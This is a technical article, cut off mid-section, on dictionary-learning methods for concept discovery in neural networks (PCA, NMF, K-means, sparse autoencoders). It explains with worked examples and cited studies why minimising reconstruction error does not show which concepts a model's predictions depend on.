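# Dictionary Learning for Concept Discovery: Why Reconstructing Activations Does Not Show What a Prediction Depends On

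## Concept extraction as dictionary learning

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, the field that studies why machine-learning models produce their outputs. It explains a neural network's predictions in terms of properties people can recognise, such as a texture, a shape or part of an object. Early methods required people to choose the concepts in advance and collect example images of each one. In concept discovery, an algorithm instead searches the network's internal activity for recurring patterns, which people then interpret.

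Most concept discovery algorithms solve some form of dictionary learning, the problem of rewriting a large collection of vectors as combinations of a shared set of building blocks. The usual objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the network's activations. It has no term for the network's output, so optimizing it does not ensure that the resulting concepts explain that output.

### Activations, concept vectors and codes

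A neural network f computes its output in layers, and choosing one layer splits the network into two functions. The encoder h consists of everything up to that layer and turns an input x into a vector of p numbers, the activation a = h(x). The readout g consists of everything after that layer and turns the activation into an output, so f(x) = g(h(x)). The output is a score or probability for each class in an image classifier, and a probability for each possible next piece of text in a language model.

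Suppose a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn produces the activation a = (4, 2, 1) in the chosen layer (real layers hold hundreds or thousands of numbers). Suppose also that an algorithm has proposed a dictionary V of two concept vectors, which are directions in the space of activations: v₁ = (1, 1, 0), which is strong in pictures of dogs' heads, and v₂ = (0, 0, 1), which is strong in pictures of grass. The combination of these vectors closest to a is 3v₁ + 1v₂ = (3, 3, 1). The coefficients (3, 1) are the code u, and the resulting explanation is "a lot of dog's head, a little grass". The residual δ = a − (3, 3, 1) = (1, −1, 0) is the part of the activation that the dictionary cannot express. The reconstruction error is the squared length of the residual, 1² + (−1)² = 2.

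Reconstruction error compares two activations. Comparing two outputs requires a different measure, commonly the KL divergence when the outputs are probabilities. Suppose the readout gives 90 per cent "St Bernard" and 10 per cent "other" for the original activation, and 80 and 20 per cent for the rebuilt one. The KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

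### One objective and four constraints

In practice an algorithm works on many inputs at once. Stack the activations of n inputs as the rows of a matrix A, their codes as the rows of U, and the k concept vectors as the columns of V. Extraction then means finding U and V such that A ≈ UVᵀ, by minimising

‖A − UVᵀ‖²,

which is the sum of the reconstruction errors over all n inputs. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the extraction methods then in use all minimise this quantity. The methods differ in what they require of U and V:

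- K-means: each row of U contains a single 1, and zeros elsewhere.
- Principal component analysis (PCA): the concept vectors are orthogonal and of unit length, VᵀV = I.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF): U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0.
- Sparse autoencoder (SAE): a neural network ψ computes the codes, U = ψ(A), and at most K coefficients per activation differ from zero.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which uses K-means to find concepts in image classifiers. ACE cuts about fifty images of one class into segments at three resolutions, resizes each segment to full image size and passes it through the network. K-means groups segments with similar activations, ACE discards the outliers, and the centre of each cluster serves as a concept vector. Because each activation belongs to exactly one cluster, its reconstruction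 is the cluster centre. This keeps reconstructions close to activations the network produces, but a segment that shows both a wheel and a window can be assigned to only one of those concepts.

PCA allows every concept to contribute to every activation. Requiring orthogonal concept vectors does not increase the reconstruction error, since any product UVᵀ can be rewritten so that the columns of V are orthonormal. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, PCA reaches the lowest total error possible with k concept vectors. However, these vectors follow the directions in which activations vary most, so a dog's head that appears in every photograph of a dog class may get no direction of its own. Coefficients can also be negative, so a PCA reconstruction may contain negative numbers even at a layer that never outputs them, such as one that ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

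In NMF, concepts can only add to one another, which pushes each of them towards a separate part of the image, and many coefficients end up at or near zero. The method needs non-negative activations, such as those that follow a ReLU. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) uses NMF in a method called ICE. ICE factorises the grid of activation vectors that an image network produces for different positions in the picture, so each concept comes with a map of where it occurs. It also keeps the residual as an explicit term, so a user can measure how much of the class score the concepts leave out.

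*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to the activations of random image crops, averaged over positions so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as the same concept. It selects images by the class the network predicted, whether or not the prediction was correct, because the aim is to describe the network rather than the labels. For a new image, CRAFT holds the dictionary fixed and solves for the best non-negative code. For the class "chain saw", it returned six concepts, which seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that express it most strongly and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer.

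Zhang and colleagues illustrate the three classical constraints by plotting instances according to how much "mouth" and how much "eyes" each contains. PCA places its axes through the middle of the cloud of points, and one of them extends into negative values that don't correspond to anything. Clustering finds sensible directions but may use two clusters for nearly the same one. NMF recovers directions close to "mouth" and "eyes" with two vectors.

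Sparse autoencoders are now a standard choice for language models. They usually have more concept vectors, called latents, than the activation has numbers, but most latents are off for any single input, which keeps its explanation short. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes the variants in one notation. One matrix and an activation function turn the activation a into the code, and a second matrix, the dictionary, turns the code back into an activation. The original variant uses a ReLU and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU sets every coefficient below a threshold to zero. All three variants leave the remaining coefficients unchanged.

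### The 2023 comparison

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and K-means on the next-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their formula also covers the sparse autoencoder, but they did not include it in this comparison. The figures below are for the ResNet50 classifier. Lower is better in every column except the share of zeros.

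| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of zeros in the code | Instability | Distance between original and rebuilt distributions | Distance of rebuilt activations from real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

To measure instability, they extracted concepts repeatedly from different subsets of the data, matched the resulting vectors across runs and compared their directions. PCA rebuilt activations best, as the theorem predicts, but its directions changed considerably from one subset to the next. They preferred NMF. On ResNet50 it is not outright best in any column, but its relative error is only 0.03 higher than PCA's, it is less than half as unstable, and it still lets an image contain several concepts at once. All five columns describe codes, concept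 vectors or activations, and none measures whether the readout still gives the same prediction from a rebuilt activation.

The earlier ICE experiments did include that check. Zhang and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions, using 5 to 50 concepts per class, and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same and how far the class score moved. PCA preserved the predictions best, followed closely by NMF, and clustering did worst. The methods ranked the same by this measure as by reconstruction error, but that does not show which individual concepts the predictions depended on.

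The same paper also tested whether people could make sense of the concepts. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. With ResNet50 and ImageNet, they chose correctly 74.4 per cent of the time for NMF, 66.3 per cent for clustering and 37.8 per cent for PCA. NMF's advantage over PCA held in all three combinations of network and dataset, but its advantage over clustering was statistically significant in only one. The preference for NMF over PCA therefore rests on readability and stability, and NMF was slightly worse than PCA in both reconstruction and agreement with the network's output.

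Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Beyond Heatmaps*, using photographs of ambulances and recreational vehicles and images of skin lesions, and found the same trade-off. For ResNet-50 on the vehicle photographs, relative error was 0.38 for PCA, 0.40 for NMF and 0.50 for K-means, and instability was 0.28, 0.09 and 0.01, respectively. They also chose NMF. The small gap in error between PCA and NMF disappears on some networks. On DenseNet-201, for example, the error was 0.59 for PCA and 0.58 for NMF.

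### Extensions of the framework since 2025

Three later papers broaden the formula but keep its basic form. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, repeat the factorisation and add archetypal analysis, in which each concept vector must be a weighted average of real activations. They also include concept bottleneck models, which are networks trained to predict concepts first and then the class from those concepts alone, often with human labels for the concepts. Such a model also learns a set of directions with non-negative coefficients, and all the activations that non-negative combinations of these directions can produce form a cone. PCA fits this description poorly because its coefficients can be negative. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi can then compare supervised and unsupervised dictionaries by checking how far the cone of an SAE contains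 the directions that people labelled. They wanted this outside reference because many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

Tang and colleagues extend the formula by letting the target differ from the input. A transcoder takes one network component's input and predicts that component's output. A crosscoder takes activations from several sources, such as several layers, and reconstructs them together. The objective is still a squared distance between two sets of internal vectors.

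In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat concepts as hidden random variables that generate the activations through an unknown mixing process. Extraction means inferring both the variables and the process from the activations alone. Each method corresponds to a set of assumptions. A typical SAE assumes that the mixing is linear, that there are more concepts than dimensions, and that few concepts are present at a time. Independent component analysis, an older statistical technique, assumes statistical independence instead of sparsity. Stating the assumptions explicitly lets researchers ask when a given set determines a unique answer. This matters in practice because the same SAE trained from different random seeds can return very different concepts.

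In each of these accounts of unsupervised extraction, the concepts depend only on internal activations, not on the readout g. Concept bottleneck models are the exception because their training includes class labels, but they learn to make their own predictions rather than explain those of an existing network.

### Extraction followed by scoring

Concept-based methods deal with the missing readout by adding a second step. ACE, ICE and CRAFT first extract a dictionary from the activations of one class, then give each concept an importance score for that class. ACE and ICE take their score from TCAV, an earlier method that uses the slope of the class score in the direction of a concept. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which measure how much the output varies when a concept's coefficient varies. Fel and colleagues describe the two steps as common to the whole family of methods. *Concept-Based Abductive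 and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still describes concept-based explanation as finding concept vectors and then determining their effect on the output.

The second step is needed because the first chooses concepts to minimise the reconstruction error, ‖A − UVᵀ‖². Fel and colleagues point out that concepts that reconstruct activations well do not necessarily matter to the prediction. They give the example of St Bernards, which are often photographed on grass. A "grass" concept may therefore be important for reconstructing the activations, but the network may still classify the dog correctly without it. Including grass in the dictionary would lower the reconstruction error, but it would also present a person with a plausible concept that the classification might not depend on.

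Ghorbani and colleagues had found a real case of this in 2019. They required concepts to be meaningful to people and to have examples that resemble one another, and listed importance as a separate requirement. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so its segments can be expected to form a coherent cluster, but in the Inception-V3 classifier they studied, the lettering on the van was important for recognising it and the asphalt was not. Importance scores can also contradict what a person would guess. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they checked contained a jersey.

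When Fel and colleagues presented CRAFT, they also gave a psychological reason for caution. Concepts that make sense to people are not necessarily the ones a network uses, yet people tend to accept a list of recognisable parts as the explanation. Fel and colleagues considered a faithful importance estimate essential to guard against this bias.

The scoring step also depends on the extraction step. To score a concept, a method changes the code u, or takes derivatives with respect to it, and runs the readout on the rebuilt activation uVᵀ. The scores therefore describe the network g(uVᵀ), which uses the reconstruction in place of the original activation. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by separating the distance between the original and rebuilt activations from the distance between the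 outputs they produce. Even if the scores add up exactly to the rebuilt network's output, that output can differ from the original network's.

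## Why low reconstruction error does not determine what matters to the output

The effect of a residual on the output depends on the residual's direction as well as its length. In the St Bernard example, the residual was δ = (1, −1, 0) and the reconstruction error was 2. If the readout computes the class score by adding the first two numbers of the activation, the original and rebuilt activations both score 6. If the readout instead takes five times the difference between those two numbers, the same residual lowers the score from 10 to 0.

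### Output error as a weighted reconstruction error

Most readouts are more complicated than a sum or a difference, but for small residuals they behave approximately like a matrix. This matrix is the Jacobian J, which holds the readout's partial derivatives at a given activation. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as the j-th number in the activation changes. Replacing a with a − δ changes the output by about −Jδ. Writing E for the average over inputs, the two kinds of error are

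output error ≈ E[δᵀJᵀJδ] and reconstruction error = E[δᵀδ].

The first expression is exact when the readout is linear. The readout for class scores is linear in a common case, where a method extracts concepts from the next-to-last layer of an image classifier.

The matrix JᵀJ weights each direction by the square of the readout's sensitivity to it. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes directions with zero weight as invisible to the output. There are often many of them. The next-to-last layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 numbers and the network has 1,000 ImageNet classes, so at least 1,048 dimensions of the activation have no effect on any class score. For a single class score, J has only one row, and every direction perpendicular to that row is invisible.

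The two errors are proportional if the readout is equally sensitive in all directions. For a fixed J, they are also proportional if the residuals are spread evenly over all directions, because the differences in sensitivity average out. The training objective ensures neither condition. For example, PCA residuals lie entirely in the directions PCA discarded. Zaher and colleagues call the general problem an objective-metric mismatch because SAEs minimise ordinary distance between activations, while the model's predictions define a different distance. They did not compute that second distance in their experiments.

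When the output is a set of probabilities, the readout first produces raw scores called logits, z, and the softmax function converts them: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For a small residual, the KL divergence between the original and rebuilt probabilities is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jδ,

where J is now the Jacobian of the logits and diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The matrix in brackets is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. The formula has no first-order term because the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when δ = 0, and its slope there is zero. The second-order term might be expected to involve the curvature of the network, but Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, showed that it does not. In the chain rule, the network's curvature is multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, so it drops out. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory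 of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) derives the same expression for a linear readout with the two distributions in the opposite order, which makes no difference at second order.

With two classes the formula reduces to ½p(1 − p) times the squared change in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the earlier example the probability of "St Bernard" fell from 90 to 80 per cent, so the log-odds fell from 2.20 to 1.39. The formula gives 0.030 and the exact KL divergence is 0.037, so the approximation is already rough for a change of this size. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 99 per cent. The same small change in the logits therefore produces about 25 times as much KL divergence at 50 per cent as at 99 per cent. Adding an equal amount to every logit does not change the output, because softmax depends only on the differences between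 them.

Liu and colleagues measured how unequal these sensitivities are in the final activation of LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small language model, just before the matrix that produces the logits. Across 1,000 passages from a word-prediction benchmark, the most sensitive direction accounted for an average of about 37 per cent of the total sensitivity, and the top ten for about 65 per cent. The activation has 2,048 dimensions, so a residual along the top direction does roughly 750 times as much damage to the output as one of the same length in an average direction.

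### Variance times sensitivity

For PCA with a linear readout, the gap between the two errors has a simple form. Suppose the activations are centred, meaning that their average is zero, and the output is a single score w·a. Let λᵢ be the variance of the activations along the i-th principal component vᵢ. Leaving out that component produces the residual (vᵢ·a)vᵢ. Its average squared length is λᵢ, and the average squared change in the score is

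λᵢ(w·vᵢ)².

Leaving out a principal component adds a mean squared error to the score equal to the component's variance, λᵢ, times the squared sensitivity of the readout to it. Principal components are uncorrelated, so the mean squared errors from leaving out several of them add up. PCA keeps the components with the largest λᵢ, but preserving the score requires keeping those with the largest product.

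A small example shows how much the two choices can differ. Let an activation consist of two uncorrelated, centred features, "grass" with variance 9 and "muzzle" with variance 1. Let the logit for "St Bernard" be 5 × muzzle, so w = (0, 5). The principal components are then the two features. The table compares three dictionaries, and its last column gives the average squared change in the logit when one concept's code is set to its mean.

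| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Squared logit error after reconstruction | Effect of removing each concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass only | 1 | 25 | Grass: 0 |
| Grass and muzzle | 0 | 0 | Grass: 0; muzzle: 25 |
| The same two directions, rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 62.5 for each |

With one component, PCA keeps grass and retains 90 per cent of the variance in the activations. But the logit computed from the reconstructed activations is the same for every input, so the dictionary retains none of the logit's variation. Muzzle is an omitted feature, meaning that the model depends on it but the dictionary cannot express it. No importance score computed from this dictionary could reveal the problem, because grass is the only concept to score.

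The two-component dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly and omits no features, but grass is now an unused concept, as in the St Bernard photographs. Importance scores can reveal this, because grass scores 0 and muzzle scores 25.

The rotated dictionary replaces the two features with v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2 and still reconstructs every activation perfectly. In terms of the new codes, the logit is about 3.54u₁ − 3.54u₂, so both concepts appear equally important. Each has an effect of 62.5, which exceeds the logit's total variance of 25 because the new codes are correlated and their contributions to the logit largely cancel. Grass varies so much more than muzzle that each new code has a correlation of 0.95 with grass and only 0.32, in absolute value, with muzzle. Someone naming the concepts from the images with the highest codes would probably label both "grass" and conclude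 that the classifier relies on grass, although the logit does not depend on it.

These formulas describe only what varies between inputs. If the muzzle had a value of 4 in every photograph of a class, it would add 20 to every logit, but its variance would be zero and PCA would give it no direction.

### An older warning from statistics

Statisticians faced the problem of omitted features decades earlier in principal component regression, which predicts a quantity from the principal components of a set of measurements. Several textbooks and articles recommended discarding components with low variance. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) called this a misconception and gave four counterexamples.

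One of Jolliffe's examples concerned the height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport from 1966 to 1973. The measurements included the air temperature at the surface and the dewpoint, the temperature at which that air would be saturated with water. The two usually rise and fall together, so their sum has a high variance and their difference a low one. Cloud height depends on humidity, which the difference measures. The last principal component was approximately this difference. It accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the total variance but was easily the most important predictor. In a study of when the monsoon arrives, the last of ten components accounted for under 1 per cent of the variance but ranked third in importance. Two statisticians had argued that such cases were unlikely because nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe replied that examples were easy to find.

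Later work explained why the textbook rule often succeeds anyway. In *On Principal Components and Regression*, Artemiou and Li (2009) explained probabilistically why the predicted quantity tends to correlate with the leading components, even though PCA never uses that quantity. In *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors*, Jones and Artemiou (2018) extended the result to more general measurements, under some assumptions about the regression vector w. Intuitively, if w points in a random direction, the sensitivity (w·vᵢ)² in the formula λᵢ(w·vᵢ)² is the same on average for every component, so the variance λᵢ decides their order. High variance is therefore reasonable evidence of importance when nothing is known about the readout. In a trained network, though, the readout's weights come from training rather than a random draw, and researchers can measure the readout's sensitivity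 directly.

### Equally good dictionaries with different importance scores

The rotated dictionary is one case of a general ambiguity. For any invertible k × k matrix R,

UVᵀ = (UR)(VR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ,

where R⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of R. The codes and the concept vectors change, but their product does not. The reconstruction error therefore stays the same, and so does the output the readout computes from the rebuilt activations. This means that adding the model's output to the training objective can't settle the choice between the two dictionaries. Importance scores do change, because they measure how the output responds to one code at a time, and R changes what each code stands for. A problem with several equally good solutions of this kind is called non-identifiable.

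The extra constraints on U and V narrow the choice. The rotated pair satisfies the PCA constraint VᵀV = I, so PCA excludes it only by also requiring uncorrelated codes. NMF allows only changes that keep every entry non-negative. An SAE allows each code only a few non-zero entries, which excludes most rotations because a rotated code usually has more of them.

A sparsity constraint doesn't always prevent an SAE from reconstructing activations with latents that don't match the true features. Suppose two true features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one occurs at a time. An SAE with three latents, along (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, reconstructs both perfectly, though none of its latents corresponds to a true feature. For the first feature, the first two latents each have a code of 0.71 and the ReLU sets the third to zero. For the second feature, the first and third latents are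 active. A penalty on the sum of the codes would be lower for a dictionary of the true features, whose codes sum to 1 instead of 1.41. A TopK rule that allows two active latents would permit either dictionary.

Tang and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2025. They assumed that activations are sums of fixed feature directions and that the features are so sparse that the loss can be approximated by treating each one as if it occurred alone. This approximate loss is zero exactly when the autoencoder maps every feature direction to its correct target. With more latents than true features, many solutions meet this condition, and some recover none of the true features. When Tang and colleagues trained on synthetic activations built from known features, they reached a loss of almost zero with concept vectors that matched none of those features. Their assumptions favor SAEs, since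 real activations may not be sums of fixed directions.

Other results identify conditions under which a dictionary is unique. Several use its spark, the smallest number of concept vectors that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if a given dictionary's spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different codes with m or fewer active concepts. For the dictionary itself to be unique, apart from the order and scale of its vectors, the codes must also be diverse enough, according to a survey of the theory in *Position* (2025). The three-latent example fails both conditions because two of its vectors are exact opposites, so its spark is 2, and it uses only two combinations of latents.

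It is unclear how often real SAEs meet these conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* cites a proof that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error has a unique set of features, but SAEs trained on real models leave some error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn have the required properties. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that recent proofs of feature recovery rely on specific assumptions about the data, such as extreme sparsity.

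This ambiguity may explain part of the disagreement between SAEs trained from different random seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one component of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity. Agreement also varies widely between models and layers. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sampled 640 features in each of three settings, including layers of the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, and found that 50, 211 and 368 of them carried over to all four other seeds. Such differences could also arise because training can stop at local optima with a somewhat higher loss.

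The features that vary between seeds may matter less than you would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information relevant to both reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature has little effect on its own. They also found that unstable features reflect low-dimensional structure that recurs across seeds, but each SAE divides it up differently. Scoring the shared subspace as a whole may therefore be safer than scoring its individual directions. In the grass and muzzle example, removing the whole two-dimensional space has the same effect on the logit in either basis.

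### How much control low error gives

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), whose method *FACE* adds a KL term to the NMF objective, argue that low reconstruction error "offers no control over predictions". In their example, a linear readout W produces the logits, and the network multiplies them by a gain α before applying softmax. A reconstruction residual δ then changes the scaled logits by αWδ, so even a tiny residual can change the probabilities greatly if α or W is large enough.

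For any given network, however, α and W are fixed, and low error does give some control. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that softmax with gain α has the constant α/2, and that no smaller constant is valid for all inputs. Writing p and p̂ for the original and rebuilt probabilities, it follows that

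‖p − p̂‖ ≤ (α/2)‖W‖‖δ‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. With α = 1 and ‖W‖ = 5, a residual of length 0.01 can't move the probabilities by more than 0.025. A residual of zero leaves them exactly as they were.

A similar limit applies to the KL divergence. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) bounds it by half the squared change in the logits, provided that the change is small. Nair's result improves on this. It implies that the softmax Fisher matrix never stretches a vector by more than ½, which lowers the bound to a quarter of the squared change and makes it valid for changes of any size. Averaging over inputs gives

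E[KL] ≤ (α²/4)‖W‖² × reconstruction error.

The reconstruction error that NMF minimises is therefore, up to a constant, an upper bound on the average of the term that Bhusal and colleagues add to it. The predicted label is an exception, because it can flip when two classes are almost tied, no matter how small the residual is.

These bounds are weak in practice because they assume that every residual points in the worst direction. Suppose that in the grass and muzzle example the only alternative class has a logit of 0. The dictionary containing only grass has an error of 1, so the bound on its average KL divergence is 6.25. Its rebuilt probabilities are always 50 and 50 per cent, so the actual value can't exceed 0.69 and the bound is uninformative. A dictionary containing only muzzle has an error of 9 and a bound of about 56, but its actual KL divergence is zero. The reconstruction error and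 the bound are both lower for the dictionary that loses the whole prediction than for the one that preserves it. Bhusal and colleagues are right that low error alone, at the levels these dictionaries reach, doesn't show that a prediction has been preserved.

For readouts with many layers, the bounds are usually looser still, because the constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each would give a combined bound of 1,024, even if no actual residual were amplified nearly that much. In language models, the readout also contains self-attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a text. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, but does have one when they are bounded, as they are in practice. *How Smooth Is Attention?*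 (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) showed that on bounded inputs the constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the text's length, and that this rate is accurate for texts of reasonable length. A text 100 times as long could have a bound ten times as large.

The dictionary with the lower reconstruction error does not always have the lower KL divergence. With the ResNet-34 classifier on ImageNet, Bhusal and colleagues measured a squared error of 0.296 for ICE and 0.451 for CRAFT, but ICE had the higher KL divergence, 0.359 against 0.240. The dictionary with the lower error had the higher KL divergence in three of their six combinations of dataset and network. In the other three, ICE did better on both measures, though in two of these its advantage in KL divergence was no larger than the variation between runs. ICE and CRAFT also prepare activations differently, so the comparison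 doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction error.

The relationship between reconstruction error and the effect on the model's predictions is much more regular within a single method. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that reconstruction error and KL divergence follow a clean power law when only the size of the SAE changes and its sparsity stays fixed. This is possibly because the residuals shrink as the SAE grows but keep pointing in similar directions, so the readout's sensitivity to them changes little. The relationship changes when the method does. In the same paper, TopK SAEs improved on earlier methods by more in their effect on the model's predictions than in reconstruction error.

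## Features the model uses that the dictionary misses

It is easiest to show that a dictionary misses features when researchers already know which features the network computes, because they can check the dictionary for each one. Researchers don't have such a list for most networks, but they can still replace activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much the output changes. A large change shows that the reconstructions left out something the readout uses, but doesn't identify what it was.

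### Equal use, unequal variance

In the grass and muzzle example, the lower-variance feature was the one that mattered. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that training can produce a similar mismatch. They trained a small four-layer network to report two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise.

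The network learned to output both features perfectly on new lists. The last layer computed each one from the next-to-last activation in a single linear step, so both played the same part in the output. To measure how strongly the activation represented a feature, the researchers predicted the activation from the feature's value by linear regression and recorded the share of variance this explained. In *Representation biases*, a later discussion of the same experiments, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one around 5 per cent.

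That difference is enough to make PCA omit the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Training the network on additional easy features moved the hard one into even later components.

The researchers also checked that the network used these weak signals. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations predicted for its two values and added or subtracted multiples of it. Shifting the activations along the hard feature's difference vector flipped the network's answer about that feature, and didn't affect its answer about the easy feature unless the shift was extremely large. The same held for the easy feature, but flipping its answer took a much larger shift. Both features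 take their two values equally often, so a tenfold gap in variance means that one difference vector is about three times as long as the other. The readout was more sensitive to the hard feature, which compensated for its low variance. This sensitivity is the (w·vᵢ)² factor in the formula λᵢ(w·vᵢ)².

The order of learning is one of two causes that explain most of the gap. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance devoted to it kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

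The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To detect whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can compute "X or Y, but not both" or "X without Y, or Y without X", and the two methods leave different patterns in the activation. The 5 per cent figure includes only the variation that follows the feature's final value. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression using every possible combination of the hard feature's inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared, and in some cases slightly reversed, when the network had learned the hard feature first.

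Rare features, present in 10 per cent of the training data, also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50 per cent. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because those features effectively receive more updates. Part of the difference in variance arises because a yes-or-no feature present with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10 per cent and 0.25 at 50 per cent. Even if the network represented both features with vectors of the same length, the rare one would explain only about a third as much variance. A dictionary can therefore leave out a rare feature with little increase in average reconstruction error, even if the output depends heavily on that feature when it occurs.

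The easier feature does not always explain more variance. In image networks without residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry activations past a layer, colour explained the most variance and was the easiest feature in the training pictures. In ResNets, which have these shortcuts, shape explained the most, although it took longest to learn. When the small network was trained with the optimiser Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one. In transformers, the design behind current language models, features with more possible values explained more variance, so the identity of a noun explained more than whether it was singular or plural. The biases mostly faded by the next-to-last layer when each picture contained three objects and the network had to compare some of them.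 In all these experiments, the variance a feature explained depended on things other than its role in the output.

Unlike ordinary training, the experiments gave every feature an equal role by design. Lampinen and colleagues cite a concurrent study of ResNets trained on ImageNet, in which simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, although complex ones still contributed. High variance may therefore be a better guide to importance in real classifiers than in these controlled tasks.

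Lampinen and colleagues trained no sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so extending their result to SAEs is an inference. They argued that SAEs could "potentially" neglect important features because squared error favours features with high variance. But an SAE has thousands of latents rather than two components, so it may be able to represent weak features too. Omitting a feature that explains 5 per cent of the variance also raises the reconstruction error noticeably, so training will leave it out only if using the latents for other features reduces the loss more.

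Ablation alone cannot show that no features were missed. As Lampinen and colleagues note in the 2025 paper, researchers usually choose what to ablate with tools such as PCA, clustering or regression. Ablation can then confirm that the directions they found matter, but it doesn't reveal the ones they missed. Ignoring variance altogether doesn't solve the problem either, because the small network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its activation are irrelevant to its answers. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the known features account for all of it. In this example, that check would quickly show that the first two principal components don't explain the answers about the hard feature.

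### A concept hidden by a slightly larger one

More direct evidence about SAEs comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) examines a task whose mechanism earlier researchers had worked out. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". To do so, it has to distinguish the name that appears once from the name that appears twice.

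The model uses components called attention heads to move information between positions in a text. Each head computes a vector called a query, which determines the positions it takes information from. In one of the heads that copy the correct name to the output, the query represents both the repeated name and the name that appears once. Ablating either representation changes the difference between the two names' log-probabilities by about 0.5, so both affect the answer.

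Makelov and colleagues first built a reference dictionary using labels. For each name in each role, they averaged the queries from all prompts with that name in that role and subtracted the overall average. The vectors were slightly but significantly longer for single names than for repeated names.

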